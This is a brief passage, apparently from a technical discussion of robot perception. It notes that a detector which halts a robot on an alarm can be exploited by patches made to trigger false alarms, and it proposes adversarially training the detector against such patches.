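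If the robot stops after an alarm, anyone with a patch that triggers the alarm can keep it from working. Adversarially training the detector might make such false alarms harder to cause, much as Underload reduces phantom objects. The training would have to include patches designed to trigger the alarm as well as those that fool the policy.
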